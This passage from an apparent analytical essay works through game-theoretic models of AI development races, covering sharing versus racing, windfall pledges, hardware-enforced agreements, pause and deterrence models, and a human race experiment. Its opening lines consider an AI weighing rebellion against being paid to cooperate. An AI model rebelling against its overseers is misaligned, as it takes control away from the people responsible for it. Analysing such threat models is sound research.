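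The proposal works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in rebelling. An AI that was almost certain of success might rebel no matter how concave its utility was, for the same reason that Bostrom's imagined nation might press its button. Bostrom's claim that an AI *need not* have diminishing returns doesn't establish how likely an AI is to lack them, and training may affect that likelihood.

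### A certain half or a gamble on everything

Suppose that A and its rival, B, can either split control evenly without risk or race for all of it. Let d be the probability of disaster in a race, and p be A's chance of winning if there is no disaster. If defeat and disaster are both worth 0, A should race only if

(1 − d) × p > u(½)

With a 70 per cent chance of winning, an actor with linear utility races if the risk of disaster, d, is below 29 per cent, since 0.7(1 − d) must be above 0.5. An actor with square-root utility never races, because it values half the control at 0.71 and even a safe race at only 0.70. An actor with squared utility races if the risk is below 64 per cent.

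The table repeats this illustration for other odds and adds an actor with saturating utility who values half the control at 0.95. Each cell gives the disaster risk below which the actor prefers to race.

| Chance of winning if there is no disaster | Linear | Square root | Square | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | never | 50% | never |
| 70% | 29% | never | 64% | never |
| 90% | 44% | 21% | 72% | never |
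| 100% | 50% | 29% | 75% | 5% |

At even odds, the linear actor refuses any risk of disaster. Linearity alone therefore doesn't explain why two equal rivals would race. At least one of them would have to be convinced that it was ahead, value full control more than twice as much as half control, or doubt that the other would share.

The results change if defeat is better than disaster. Suppose the winner still gets all the control but treats the loser well enough that defeat is as good as holding a tenth of it. With a 70 per cent chance of winning, the linear actor now races if the risk of disaster is below 32 per cent. The actor with square-root utility, who previously never raced, now does so if the risk is below 11 per cent. In the earlier examples, a better outcome for the loser made racers take more precautions. It can also do so here once the race has begun, but it makes racing more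 attractive relative to sharing.

The altruist whose rival would do 80 per cent as much good values an even split at 0.9 and a race without disaster at 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, and so races only if the risk of disaster is below about 4 per cent. The threshold is 29 per cent for a linear actor who thinks a rival's control is worthless.

### Why rivals may race anyway

When racing could destroy the prize, both sides usually do better by sharing it. Suppose two actors value control linearly, racing carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster, and A has a 70 per cent chance of winning if there is no disaster. Racing is then worth 0.56 to A and 0.24 to B, so both would do better with any split that gives A between 56 and 76 per cent. With square-root utility, A would accept as little as 31 per cent and B as little as 6 per cent, which leaves much more room for a deal. With squared utility, A would want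 at least 75 per cent and B at least 49 per cent, so no split could satisfy both.

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon raised a similar puzzle about war. War is costly, so two sides that expect to fight should usually find a settlement that both prefer. Fearon's explanations for their failure include promises that nobody can enforce and private information that each side has reasons to misrepresent. Robert Powell later emphasised rapid shifts in power. All three can also prevent a deal in an AI race.

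Bostrom gives examples of promises that failed because of mistrust. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly and let an international agency control uranium mining and nuclear technology. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily have been outvoted. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him because the United States was unwilling to share even milking technology.

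Concave utility makes a doubtful promise easier to accept. Suppose two actors have equal chances of winning, each thinks the other is only 80 per cent likely to honour an even split, and a broken promise leaves the victim with nothing. If their utility is linear, the deal is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and racing is better at any disaster risk below 20 per cent. If it is square-root, the deal is worth 0.8 × √0.5 ≈ 0.57, more than the 0.5 they would expect from a race with no disaster risk.

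A promise to share control within a winning coalition may not hold. In Bostrom's example, 60 members of a group of 100 seize power from the rest, and 35 of the 60 could then do the same to the other 25. Everyone in the original group therefore has a reason to uphold the existing rules. The example also suggests that a lab or state that joined a coalition for a tenth of the control would need assurance that its partners could not later take that share away.

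Shifting power can cause a race even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose two actors with linear utility have equal chances today, but A's chance of winning will be 90 per cent next year. Racing carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster, so racing now is worth 0.4 to each. An even split would be better for both, but next year A could get 0.72 by racing and would refuse anything less. B could then keep at most 0.28, so it prefers to race now unless A can commit not to use its future advantage. With square-root utility, A would accept a 52 per cent share next year. B might then be willing to wait, if it trusted A not to demand much more.

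Private information can prevent a deal when both sides are too optimistic. If each of two linear actors thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 20 per cent, each wants at least 56 per cent of the control, which adds up to 112 per cent. Sharing evidence could correct one of them, but each side gains by appearing stronger than it is, and evidence of real progress might help the other catch up. Bostrom adds that a country might stay out of a joint project for fear that its partners would use the shared findings in a secret project of their own. If the two optimists had square-root utility instead, each would accept 31 per cent, so an even split would still be possible.

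### Pledging part of the prize

The windfall clause described earlier brings rivals closer to sharing. In the model of Bova and colleagues, if the winner gives away a share τ of the prize and f is the companies' enmity towards the donations, a safe victory is worth

(1 − τ) + τ(1 − f) = 1 − τf

and a rival's safe victory is worth

(1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − f)

The second formula is higher than 1 − e whenever the companies prefer the donations to a rival's victory. The pledge also shrinks the gap between winning and losing from e to e(1 − τ), and so lowers the companies' effective enmity.

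If the companies pledge everything, their effective enmity is 0, they all take full precautions, and each gets 1 − f whoever wins. The pledge is therefore worthwhile if 1 − f is more than each company would expect to get without it. Bova and colleagues calculate that f must be below about 0.4 for two companies with public information, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 2, where μ is the maximum capability in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. For five companies, their formula gives a limit of about 0.67, which is above the companies' enmity towards each other. Each of the five would gain from pledging everything even to causes it liked less than its rivals, because the race is so dangerous without the pledge.

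The companies can also agree on a clause later, once they know who is ahead. If the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of s, the smallest pledge that makes full precautions worthwhile is

τ = (1 − s)/(1 − fs)

In the earlier example, the leader had an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, and chose a safety level of 0.4. If f is 0.2, the companies need to pledge about 65 per cent of the prize. The leader's expected utility then rises from 0.4 to 0.87 and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.70. Such a clause benefits the leader whenever f is below 1/(1 + s), which is about 0.71 here.

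Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor joins, so that no company can enjoy the safety without signing. They find that companies rarely want to leave a clause they signed early as they learn about each other's capabilities, although the leader may want a weaker one. They conclude that such promises are highly credible, but this conclusion covers only the period before someone wins. Afterwards, the winner could gain τf (about 0.13 in the example) by keeping the money. Choosing causes that the companies value highly would reduce f and therefore this temptation.

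These formulas assume that the value of the prize is linear in the share the winner keeps. If the private value of profits rose with their square root, a winner who gave away half would lose only 29 per cent of that value. Companies might sign the pledge more readily, but it would also reduce the private reward for winning by less.

### Agreements backed by hardware

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider making promises enforceable by attaching a security processor to each advanced AI chip. The processor could prove to other countries how the chip had been used, or prevent the chip from breaking agreed rules. To reassure countries that distrust each other's designs, each device might contain two such processors, one from each bloc, and shut down if their outputs didn't match.

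Their model has two states that have already agreed to limit AI development. Keeping to the agreement is worth 1 to each, winning a race is worth V, and losing is worth 0, the same as disaster. Let d be the risk of disaster in a race and q the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win if there is no disaster. The agreement is stable if

V × (1 − d) × q < 1

This is the share-or-gamble comparison on a different scale. If the agreement gives each state half the control, V is 1/u(½), which is 2 under linear utility, 1.41 under square-root utility and 4 under squared utility. Aarne and Petrie put V between 2 and 10 for states that value resources linearly, depending on how much those states would have under the agreement. They put it near 1 for states that care little about gaining more than they already have.

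Aarne and Petrie set V at 1.5 as a reasonable compromise and assume a disaster risk of at least 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and Aarne and Petrie expect the danger to be greater without international coordination. With these values, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheat has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. If V is 2, a 56 per cent chance is enough, and the disaster risk would have to be about a third to bring the threshold back to roughly 75 per cent. The case for the agreement therefore depends heavily on states having diminishing returns to control.

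The inequality also implies that if the disaster risk is above 1 − 1/V, even a state that is certain to win has no reason to cheat. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/V, which doesn't follow from their own condition. The two are equal when V is 2, but if V is 4, the agreement is safe only when the disaster risk is above 75 per cent, not 25 per cent as their threshold implies.

The hardware affects stability mainly through q. If chips only report violations, the other side can respond quickly, which keeps q close to one half. But both sides still have powerful chips that they can use however they like, so the agreement could collapse into a sudden and dangerous race. Chips that block violations avoid this problem unless one state gets around the controls, in which case its rivals would still be bound by them and q could be much higher.

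Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer conquest by other humans to destruction by AI. This preference makes cheating more tempting, as in the share-or-gamble example, because losing the race is no longer as bad as disaster. If defeat is worth 0.2, V is 1.5, d is 0.1 and q is 0.7, cheating is worth 0.9 × (0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.2), or almost exactly 1, compared with about 0.95 if defeat is worth nothing.

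A state that is far ahead may refuse to join an equal agreement. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, V is 1.5 and the disaster risk is 10 per cent, racing is worth 1.08 to it and the agreement is worth 1. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions. These would have to raise the agreement's value to the leader by at least 8 per cent. If the disaster risk were 20 per cent, racing would be worth 0.96, and the leader would join without concessions.

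## Whether a shared disaster deters the racers

In some models, the racers all stop if the disaster, which would ruin every one of them, is bad enough. In others, not even the threat of human extinction slows them down. The models differ mainly in what happens when one side holds back. Nobody may build the AI, a slower and safer contest may continue, or the rival may deploy a dangerous AI anyway.

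### When a pause means that nobody builds it

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, describes the simplest case. If both sides pause, each gets 0. Otherwise, a side gets W if it wins with a safe AI, −W if its rival does, and −D if there is a disaster. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability q. If both sides build, they are equally likely to win, so the possible gain and loss of W cancel and each side expects −qD.

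| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| Build | (1 − q)W − qD | −qD |

Against a rival that builds, it is always better to build too. The risk of disaster is q either way, and building at least gives an even chance of winning. Against a rival that pauses, pausing is better if qD is greater than (1 − q)W, which means

q > W/(W + D)

Below this threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each side builds regardless of what the other does. Above it, the game is a trust game, and a mutual pause is stable as long as each side expects the other to keep to it. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good (D = 9W), the threshold is 10 per cent.

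The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that deterrence can't work unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". The formula gives a threshold of 50 per cent when D equals W, meaning that disaster is as bad as defeat. The threshold falls to 20 per cent for someone who thinks disaster is four times as bad as defeat. It rises above 50 per cent only for someone who would prefer disaster to defeat, or who thinks victory would be good enough to outweigh an equal chance of disaster. One commenter suggested that some leaders might come close to the second view, because a superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

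The threshold doesn't depend on how bad defeat is, because a side that builds alone can't be defeated. But the severity of defeat does affect how much the two sides have to trust each other. Suppose D is 9W and q is 20 per cent. If the rival pauses, pausing is better than building by W. If the rival builds, pausing is worse by 0.8W. A side should therefore pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will build is below 56 per cent. If defeat were four times as bad, that limit would fall to 33 per cent.

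If its rival pauses, a side can pause too and keep the status quo for certain, or keep racing and gamble on victory. Risk aversion makes the certain option more attractive, as it does when that option is a guaranteed share of control.

The matrix assumes only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The essay's author notes in a reply to a comment that if a loser's AI is dangerous too, pausing can be the best choice whatever the rival does. Suppose each side's AI independently has a probability q of causing a disaster. Pausing then removes one of two dangers even if the rival builds, and is the better choice whenever q is above W/D. When D is 9W, that threshold is about 11 per cent. A trust game would arise only when q is between 10 and 11 per cent, and above that neither side would need to trust the other.

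### When a safe contest goes on

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* models a mutual pause as a continued competition in which both states take full precautions and one of them wins with a safe superintelligence. A state that is behind may therefore have little to gain from a mutual pause.

Let p be A's chance of winning, s and t the safety levels of A and B, a the winner's advantage and C the cost of disaster. A's own safe victory is worth 1, B's safe victory is worth 1 − a to A, and disaster is worth −C. A's expected utility is

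EU(A) = p × [s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p) × [t(1 − a) − (1 − t)C]

When a is 1, the winner takes all and defeat is worth 0, so disaster is worse than defeat if C is above 0. As before, a state has a safety level of 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races, and the logistic rule sets the chances of winning.

Suppose that the states are level, a is 1 and the noise, σ, is 0.1. As the earlier calculation showed, racing while B pauses raises A's chance of a safe victory from 50 to about 70 per cent but brings a 12 per cent risk of disaster. Pausing is better if

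0.5 > 0.695 − 0.123C

which requires C to be at least 1.6. A mutual pause is therefore stable if disaster costs at least 1.6 times the value of winning.

A would have to consider disaster much worse to pause alone. If B races, pausing cuts A's chance of a safe victory from 42.5 to 18 per cent. It lowers the total risk of disaster by less than 3 percentage points, because B usually wins and does so hastily. A would therefore pause only if it considered disaster at least 8.9 times as bad as winning is good.

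A smaller winner's advantage, a, lowers both thresholds for C. With a at 0.7, a mutual pause is stable if C is at least 0.8, and a lone pause is worthwhile if C is at least 5.9. The thresholds for enmity, e = a/(1 + C), are the same for every value of a. A level state keeps to a mutual pause if its enmity is below 0.39 and pauses alone if it is below 0.10.

Luck also favors a pause, because haste then improves a state's chances less. If σ is 0.2 and a is 1, the thresholds for C are about 0.8 for a mutual pause and 2.2 for a lone one.

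The paper divides the possible outcomes into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, both outcomes are stable, and the states need to be confident in each other to reach the better one. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The paper's formulas give these ranges for C when σ is 0.1 and a is 1:

| Leader's advantage in capability | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
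|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | none | above 4.3 |
| 0.3 | none | none | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

With a lead of 0.3, the leader would gain so little by rushing that it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard would win only 5 per cent of the time in a safe contest, so it races unless a disaster would be very bad for it. Trust between the two is then irrelevant, and an agreement would need to offer the laggard more than the leader's promise to be careful.

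Preemption covers more than the prisoner's dilemma. With a lead of 0.1 and a C of 1, for example, the leader would pause if the laggard did. It races only because the laggard will race whether or not the leader pauses.

For comparison with the first model, suppose that a pause stopped both states, and that each valued the status quo at 0.5, halfway between defeat and victory. The laggard that is 0.3 behind would then accept the pause more readily, keeping to it if C were above 2.3 instead of 3.9. Level states would be more tempted to break it, and would need a C of 2.3 instead of 1.6, because a state that broke the pause would have no competitor left and would be certain to win.

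The paper argues that the perceived cost of disaster has been rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. Its evidence includes open letters from AI researchers, a 2023 poll in which 61 per cent of Americans agreed that AI poses risks to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit the same year. These show growing concern, but most don't separate the cost of a disaster from its probability. The model also depends on how governments would compare a disaster with defeat by a rival, and none of this evidence measures that.

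### When one country is certain to build AGI

Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each country chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk, without knowing the other's choice. The country that succeeds first gets a positive payoff A, and the other gets a positive payoff B from adopting the technology later. Accelerating makes the AGI more dangerous for everyone.

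Even when the perceived risks exceed the benefits of being first, the countries may still accelerate, although cooperation becomes more stable.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why both outcomes are possible. Suppose that A is 10 and B is 4, that a country that accelerates alone is first 80 per cent of the time, and that an AGI built in haste costs each country c on average. If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 30 percentage points, which is worth 0.3 × (10 − 4) = 1.8, but it also adds an expected cost of 0.8c. Mutual restraint is therefore stable if c is above 2.25.

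If its rival accelerates, a country that holds back has a 20 per cent chance of building AGI first, and its AGI would be safer. Holding back therefore avoids 0.2c in expected harm but forgoes 1.8 in expected gains, so it is worthwhile only if c is above 9. If c is between 2.25 and 9, the countries may both hold back or both accelerate, depending on what each expects the other to do.

A larger payoff for the second country would make restraint easier. If B were 8, mutual restraint would be stable at any c above 0.75.

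Now suppose a country that accelerates alone always gets AGI first. If its rival accelerates, a country can no longer reduce the danger by holding back, because the rival will build risky AGI anyway. The cost c is then the same whatever the country does, so it should accelerate however large c is. Mutual restraint can still be stable, because a country that accelerates while its rival holds back creates a danger that would not otherwise exist.

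### When the rival deploys anyway

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a whole model around this last possibility. He assumes two risk-neutral players, either of which can end the race by deploying its AGI. The player that deploys is the leader, and the other is the follower. The prize is worth V, deployment costs I, the AGI is safe with probability s, and the follower gets a share k of the prize. A disaster costs each player D. The payoffs are

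Leader: s(1 − k)V − (1 − s)D − I

Follower: skV − (1 − s)D

A player wants to deploy first if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The term (1 − s)D appears in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The players deploy once the prize reaches

V = I/[s(1 − 2k)]

For example, suppose that deployment costs 1, the AGI is 80 per cent likely to be safe, a disaster costs 20 and the follower gets nothing. A player then deploys once the prize is worth 1.25, and this threshold stays the same if a disaster costs 100 or 1,000.

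A player with no rival would wait until its expected payoff was positive, which happens when V reaches 6.25. When V is between 1.25 and 6.25, a range Tan calls the suicide region, players deploy despite expecting a loss. If the prize is worth 3, the leader's expected payoff is −2.6 and the follower's is −4. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but that isn't one of the options Tan compares.

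The suicide region widens as the disaster becomes worse. With a D of 100, it runs from 1.25 to 26.25. Only the upper limit rises, which is the prize value needed to justify the risk. The lower limit stays where it was, so the players don't become more eager to deploy.

In this model, deployment depends on the probability of a disaster but not on its severity. If new evidence lowered the estimated chance of safety from 80 to 40 per cent, the players would deploy at 2.5 instead of 1.25, because they would be less likely to enjoy the prize. Tan predicts that disasters humanity survives ("warning shots") will fail to stop the race because they leave the prize intact, but in his model they could delay deployment if they made the players more pessimistic about safety.

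In Tan's view, his model describes a race already under way, while the model by Abraham and colleagues describes the choice before the race starts. He also contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons. In a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so the damage from war counts only against attacking. In his AGI race, a state faces the same danger whether or not it deploys.

Tan proposes two remedies, one of which is a liability that falls only on the leader. If the leader had to pay an extra 2D after a disaster, it would account for the harm to both players and deploy only when a planner concerned for both would want it to. In the example, this would raise the deployment point from 1.25 to 11.25. Nobody could collect the money after an extinction, so he suggests that developers post it in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate.

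This design doesn't quite match his formula, in which the leader pays only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. If an uncertified leader always loses its deposit, a smaller deposit is enough. In the example, a certain loss of 8 deters as much as a 20 per cent chance of losing 40. But the leader couldn't pay even the smaller sum if D represents the loss of everything, and Tan accepts that liability would work best for less extreme disasters.

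The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 44 per cent of it for deployment to match the planner's choice. As the harm from disaster grows, the required share approaches one half. Tan adds that inspections would calm the race while neither side was close to success, but might set off a sprint near the end if the side that was behind learned that its rival was about to deploy. He therefore recommends combining inspections with prize sharing.

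### Does the cancellation survive?

The cost of disaster cancels only if the danger is exactly the same whether or not a player deploys. Holding back might reduce the danger if the rival used the extra time to improve safety, or if it might decide not to deploy at all. Suppose that the chance of disaster is d if the player deploys and h if it holds back, and that the follower gets nothing. The player should deploy if

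(1 − d)V > I + (d − h)D

The calculation again includes the cost of disaster, multiplied by the reduction in risk from restraint. The table keeps the earlier values, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster if the player deploys, and shows how valuable the prize must be for the player to deploy.

| Chance of disaster if the player holds back | D = 20 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 15% | 2.5 | 7.5 |
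| 10% | 3.75 | 13.75 |
| 0% | 6.25 | 26.25 |

A reduction of 5 percentage points doubles the deployment point when D is 20 and multiplies it by six when D is 100. For the largest disasters, even a tiny effect on the total risk would matter more than the cost of deployment. The cancellation is therefore fragile for large disasters, where it is most alarming.

A more costly disaster can also give a player a stronger reason to deploy. This happens when the player believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, and so expects holding back to raise the risk of disaster. Tan calls the extra incentive the saviour premium. In the example with a D of 20, a player who thinks its AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75 per cent chance would deploy even if the prize were worthless. If each player believes its own AGI is the safer one, at least one of them is wrong,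 but both hurry.

Risk aversion makes less difference. Suppose disaster is the same outcome for everyone, regardless of who paid for deployment. Deploying then doesn't change the chance of disaster, so any player that prefers victory to defeat should deploy, however risk-averse it is, as in a race with only two outcomes.

Tan's own payoffs are an exception, because his leader loses the deployment cost even in a disaster, and a risk-averse player minds this loss more when it is already ruined. If D is 20 and the player has constant absolute risk aversion of 0.1, it would deploy at about 3.2 instead of 1.25. If D were 40, it would never deploy. But this depends on people caring about the deployment cost after a catastrophe, which makes little sense if the catastrophe kills them. Risk aversion is more likely to matter when restraint lowers the total risk, because a risk-averse player can then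 give more weight to the disaster that restraint might prevent.

### When the rival can see a pause and follow it

Fudenberg and Koh study a race in which a player that holds back can influence its rival, which it can't do in Tan's model. Two risk-neutral firms each develop a technology until they decide to stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Development carries a risk of a disaster that ends all profits, and this risk depends on how advanced the leading firm is. Once both firms have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

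The firms compare the risk of disaster with the proportional gain in profit. A 2 per cent chance of disaster lowers a firm's expected value by 2 per cent, so another month of development is worthwhile if it would permanently raise profits by 3 per cent. Patience doesn't change this comparison, because the gain and the loss apply to the same stream of future profits.

If the firms can see each other's decisions immediately, they never go beyond the point where the disaster rate rises to equal the proportional gain for two level firms. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. But that point may come very late, because each firm counts the profits it would take from its rival by moving ahead, even though neither can gain this way if they advance together.

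In one of the paper's numerical examples, the prize grows by 0.3 per unit of time, and competition for shares of it adds another 0.5 to each firm's proportional gain when they are level. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 and grows by 40 per cent per unit of time, compounded continuously. In the paper's equilibrium, the firms stop after about 3.5 units of time, when the disaster rate reaches 0.8 and they have accepted a total disaster risk of about 78 per cent. If the firms always split the prize evenly, they would stop after about 1 unit, with a total risk of 22 per cent.

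A higher disaster rate does deter these firms. If the rate started at 0.4 instead of 0.2, they would go no further than about 1.7 units, but the total risk would still be as high as 63 per cent.

Slow detection can undo this. If a firm stops and its rival takes a long time to notice, the rival keeps advancing, which reduces the first firm's profits and prolongs the risk of disaster. When the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In one example, this happens only when the average delay is more than 15 units of time, whereas two firms that kept racing would last an average of 1 unit before a disaster. With faster detection, both firms eventually stop, but each would like the other to stop first, so they may advance too far while they wait.

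Distrust is more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that each firm might be a "crazy" type that never stops. If the firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, rational firms may both stop at once or both race forever. With high trust, they are unlikely to race forever, and the chance falls further as trust grows.

When firms don't trust each other, better monitoring can make matters worse. Suppose that two firms have agreed to stop on a certain date. Either could cheat by continuing until it had proof that its rival had stopped. Better monitoring would bring that proof sooner, which makes cheating less dangerous and so more tempting, but if both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

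In the paper's example, each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. With an average detection delay of 2.5 units, an agreement to stop together can hold. If the delay falls to 1 unit, the agreement collapses and both firms race to disaster. If it falls to 0.5, stopping becomes possible again, because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow quickly. So little trust is enough because the disaster rate in this example is very high, which makes continuing almost hopeless, so the example is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

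The model also depends on stopping being safe. If the danger continued after development ended, for instance because the AI remained in use, stopping would only prevent the risk from growing further. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms would then compare the proportional gain in profit with

(rate at which the disaster rate is rising)/(discount rate + disaster rate)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the disaster rate is 2 per cent a year and rising by 1 percentage point a year, and that the discount rate is 3 per cent. The firms stop if the proportional gain is below 20 per cent. If the disaster rate were already 10 per cent and rising equally fast, they would stop only if the gain were below about 8 per cent. The firms would race for longer in a more dangerous world because they would expect less future value to protect.

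### Three reasons to hurry

Gan tries to measure how much of the labs' haste comes from competition. In his model, labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time, so each month of delay reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's stake. Gan asks how large that reduction must be before a lab accepts the delay.

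With three labs, Gan's main calibration puts this hurdle at 8.3 per cent a month, which consists of

- 0.25 points for discounting, since every lab would like its profits sooner
- 0.50 points for the shared hazard, since each lab counts only a third of the risk it creates
- 7.5 points for the contest, since an earlier arrival improves a lab's chance of winning the main commercial prize.

If the labs chose a common pace together, only discounting would remain, and they would accept a month of delay for a reduction of just 0.25 per cent. The results are very different:

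| | Length of the period studied | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common pace | 69 months | 6% |

The period runs from AI that automates the work of machine learning engineers to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Removing the contest first closes about 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and a common pace. If we instead start by making each lab count the whole risk it creates, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger acts as if its chance of the prize were worth three times as much.

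These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The 7.5 points are therefore what the other two causes leave unexplained. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the hurdle falls to 1.7 per cent a month, and the contest accounts for 20 to 69 per cent of the gap, depending on the order. If the chance is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest produces the assumed pace. Gan notes that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5 to 10 per cent.

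The contest in this model is also some way from winner-take-all, since a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 per cent chance of the prize. If a head start mattered twice as much, the labs would put everything they could into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 81 per cent, compared with 49 per cent if it mattered half as much.

If one of the three labs slows to the common pace, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This is about a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve.

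Requiring labs to do more safety research would lead them to race harder, which would offset some of the benefit. If every lab had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would be 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if the labs also kept to a common pace. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan expects it to leave the speed of the race unchanged for this reason.

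### What decides between deterrence and racing

A shared disaster deters a racer to the extent that the racer's own restraint makes the disaster less likely. To compare the main assumptions using the same numbers, suppose that victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and disaster −C. Suppose also that two evenly matched racers each have a safety level of 0.85 if they race, and that σ is 0.1 where a hasty racer competes with a careful one. If nobody builds the AI, each racer gets 0.5.

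| What happens if A holds back | Fall in the total risk of disaster | C above which A holds back |
|---|---|---|
| B holds back too, and nobody builds it | 15 points | 2.3 |
| B holds back too, and a safe contest goes on | 12 points | 1.6 |
| B races, but A might still win safely | 3 points | 8.9 |
| B deploys and is certain to win | 0 points | no value is high enough |

People who argue that no disaster could stop the race usually have something like the last row in mind, while people who think a pause is possible are usually thinking of the first two. They may agree about how terrible a disaster would be and still disagree about whether it would deter anyone. Deterrence also depends on disaster being worse than defeat, because A would race in every row if C were 0.

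A racer rarely knows which row of the table applies, because it doesn't know what its rival will do. Suppose A knows that a mutual pause would lead to a safe contest, but is unsure whether B will race. A should then pause only if it thinks the chance that B will race is below 21 per cent when C is 2, or below 69 per cent when C is 4. The racers therefore need less trust in each other to pause when the disaster would be worse, provided that pausing makes it less likely.

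## How people, AI models, companies and states behave in races

Two experiments in 2026 put players in a small version of an AI race to see how they behaved. The players were people in one experiment and language models in the other. Both experiments use a design from *To regulate or not*, the 2019 model by The Anh Han and three colleagues.

### The model behind the experiments

In Han's model, each developer must complete a fixed number of steps, and at every step it chooses Safe or Unsafe. Choosing Unsafe lets it work s times as fast and saves the cost of precautions, but risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback rises with the share of its steps that were Unsafe, up to a maximum of p. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize, and developers who tie share it.

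In evolutionary game theory models of the race, a population of developers plays repeatedly in pairs, and those that earn little tend to copy those that earn more. The developers don't calculate expected utilities. Researchers use these models to study which habits spread.

Suppose the prize is so large that nothing else matters, and count earnings per unit of time. Two Safe developers get half a prize each. Two Unsafe developers finish s times sooner, so each averages (1 − p)s/2. Mutual safety is therefore better for both when

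p > 1 − 1/s

Safety may still fail to spread. Against a rival equally likely to be Safe or Unsafe, a Safe developer averages 1/4, because it gets half the prize from a Safe rival and nothing from an Unsafe one. An Unsafe developer gets the whole prize from a Safe rival and half from an Unsafe one, and so averages (1 − p) × 3s/4. Safety does better only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If Unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Everyone gains from working unsafely below the lower threshold, and safe work spreads without regulation above the upper one. In between, unsafe work spreads even though all the developers would earn more if they all worked safely, and Han and his colleagues would regulate only in this range. If the prize is very distant, profits along the way matter more than winning, and the model implies that developers should be encouraged to take more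 risks when the danger is low.

The thresholds assume that any developer may race any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the developers in networks instead. A grid in which each developer races four neighbours changed very little, but Unsafe play fell under almost all conditions when a few developers had many rivals and most had only a few.

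### What people did

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) turned the model into a game for two people, each playing a company. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Against a Safe rival, Safe paid 1 unit a round and Unsafe paid 2.4. Against an Unsafe rival, Safe paid 0.6 and Unsafe paid 2. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

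Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum probability of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. For example, a winner in the 90 per cent group who had played Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

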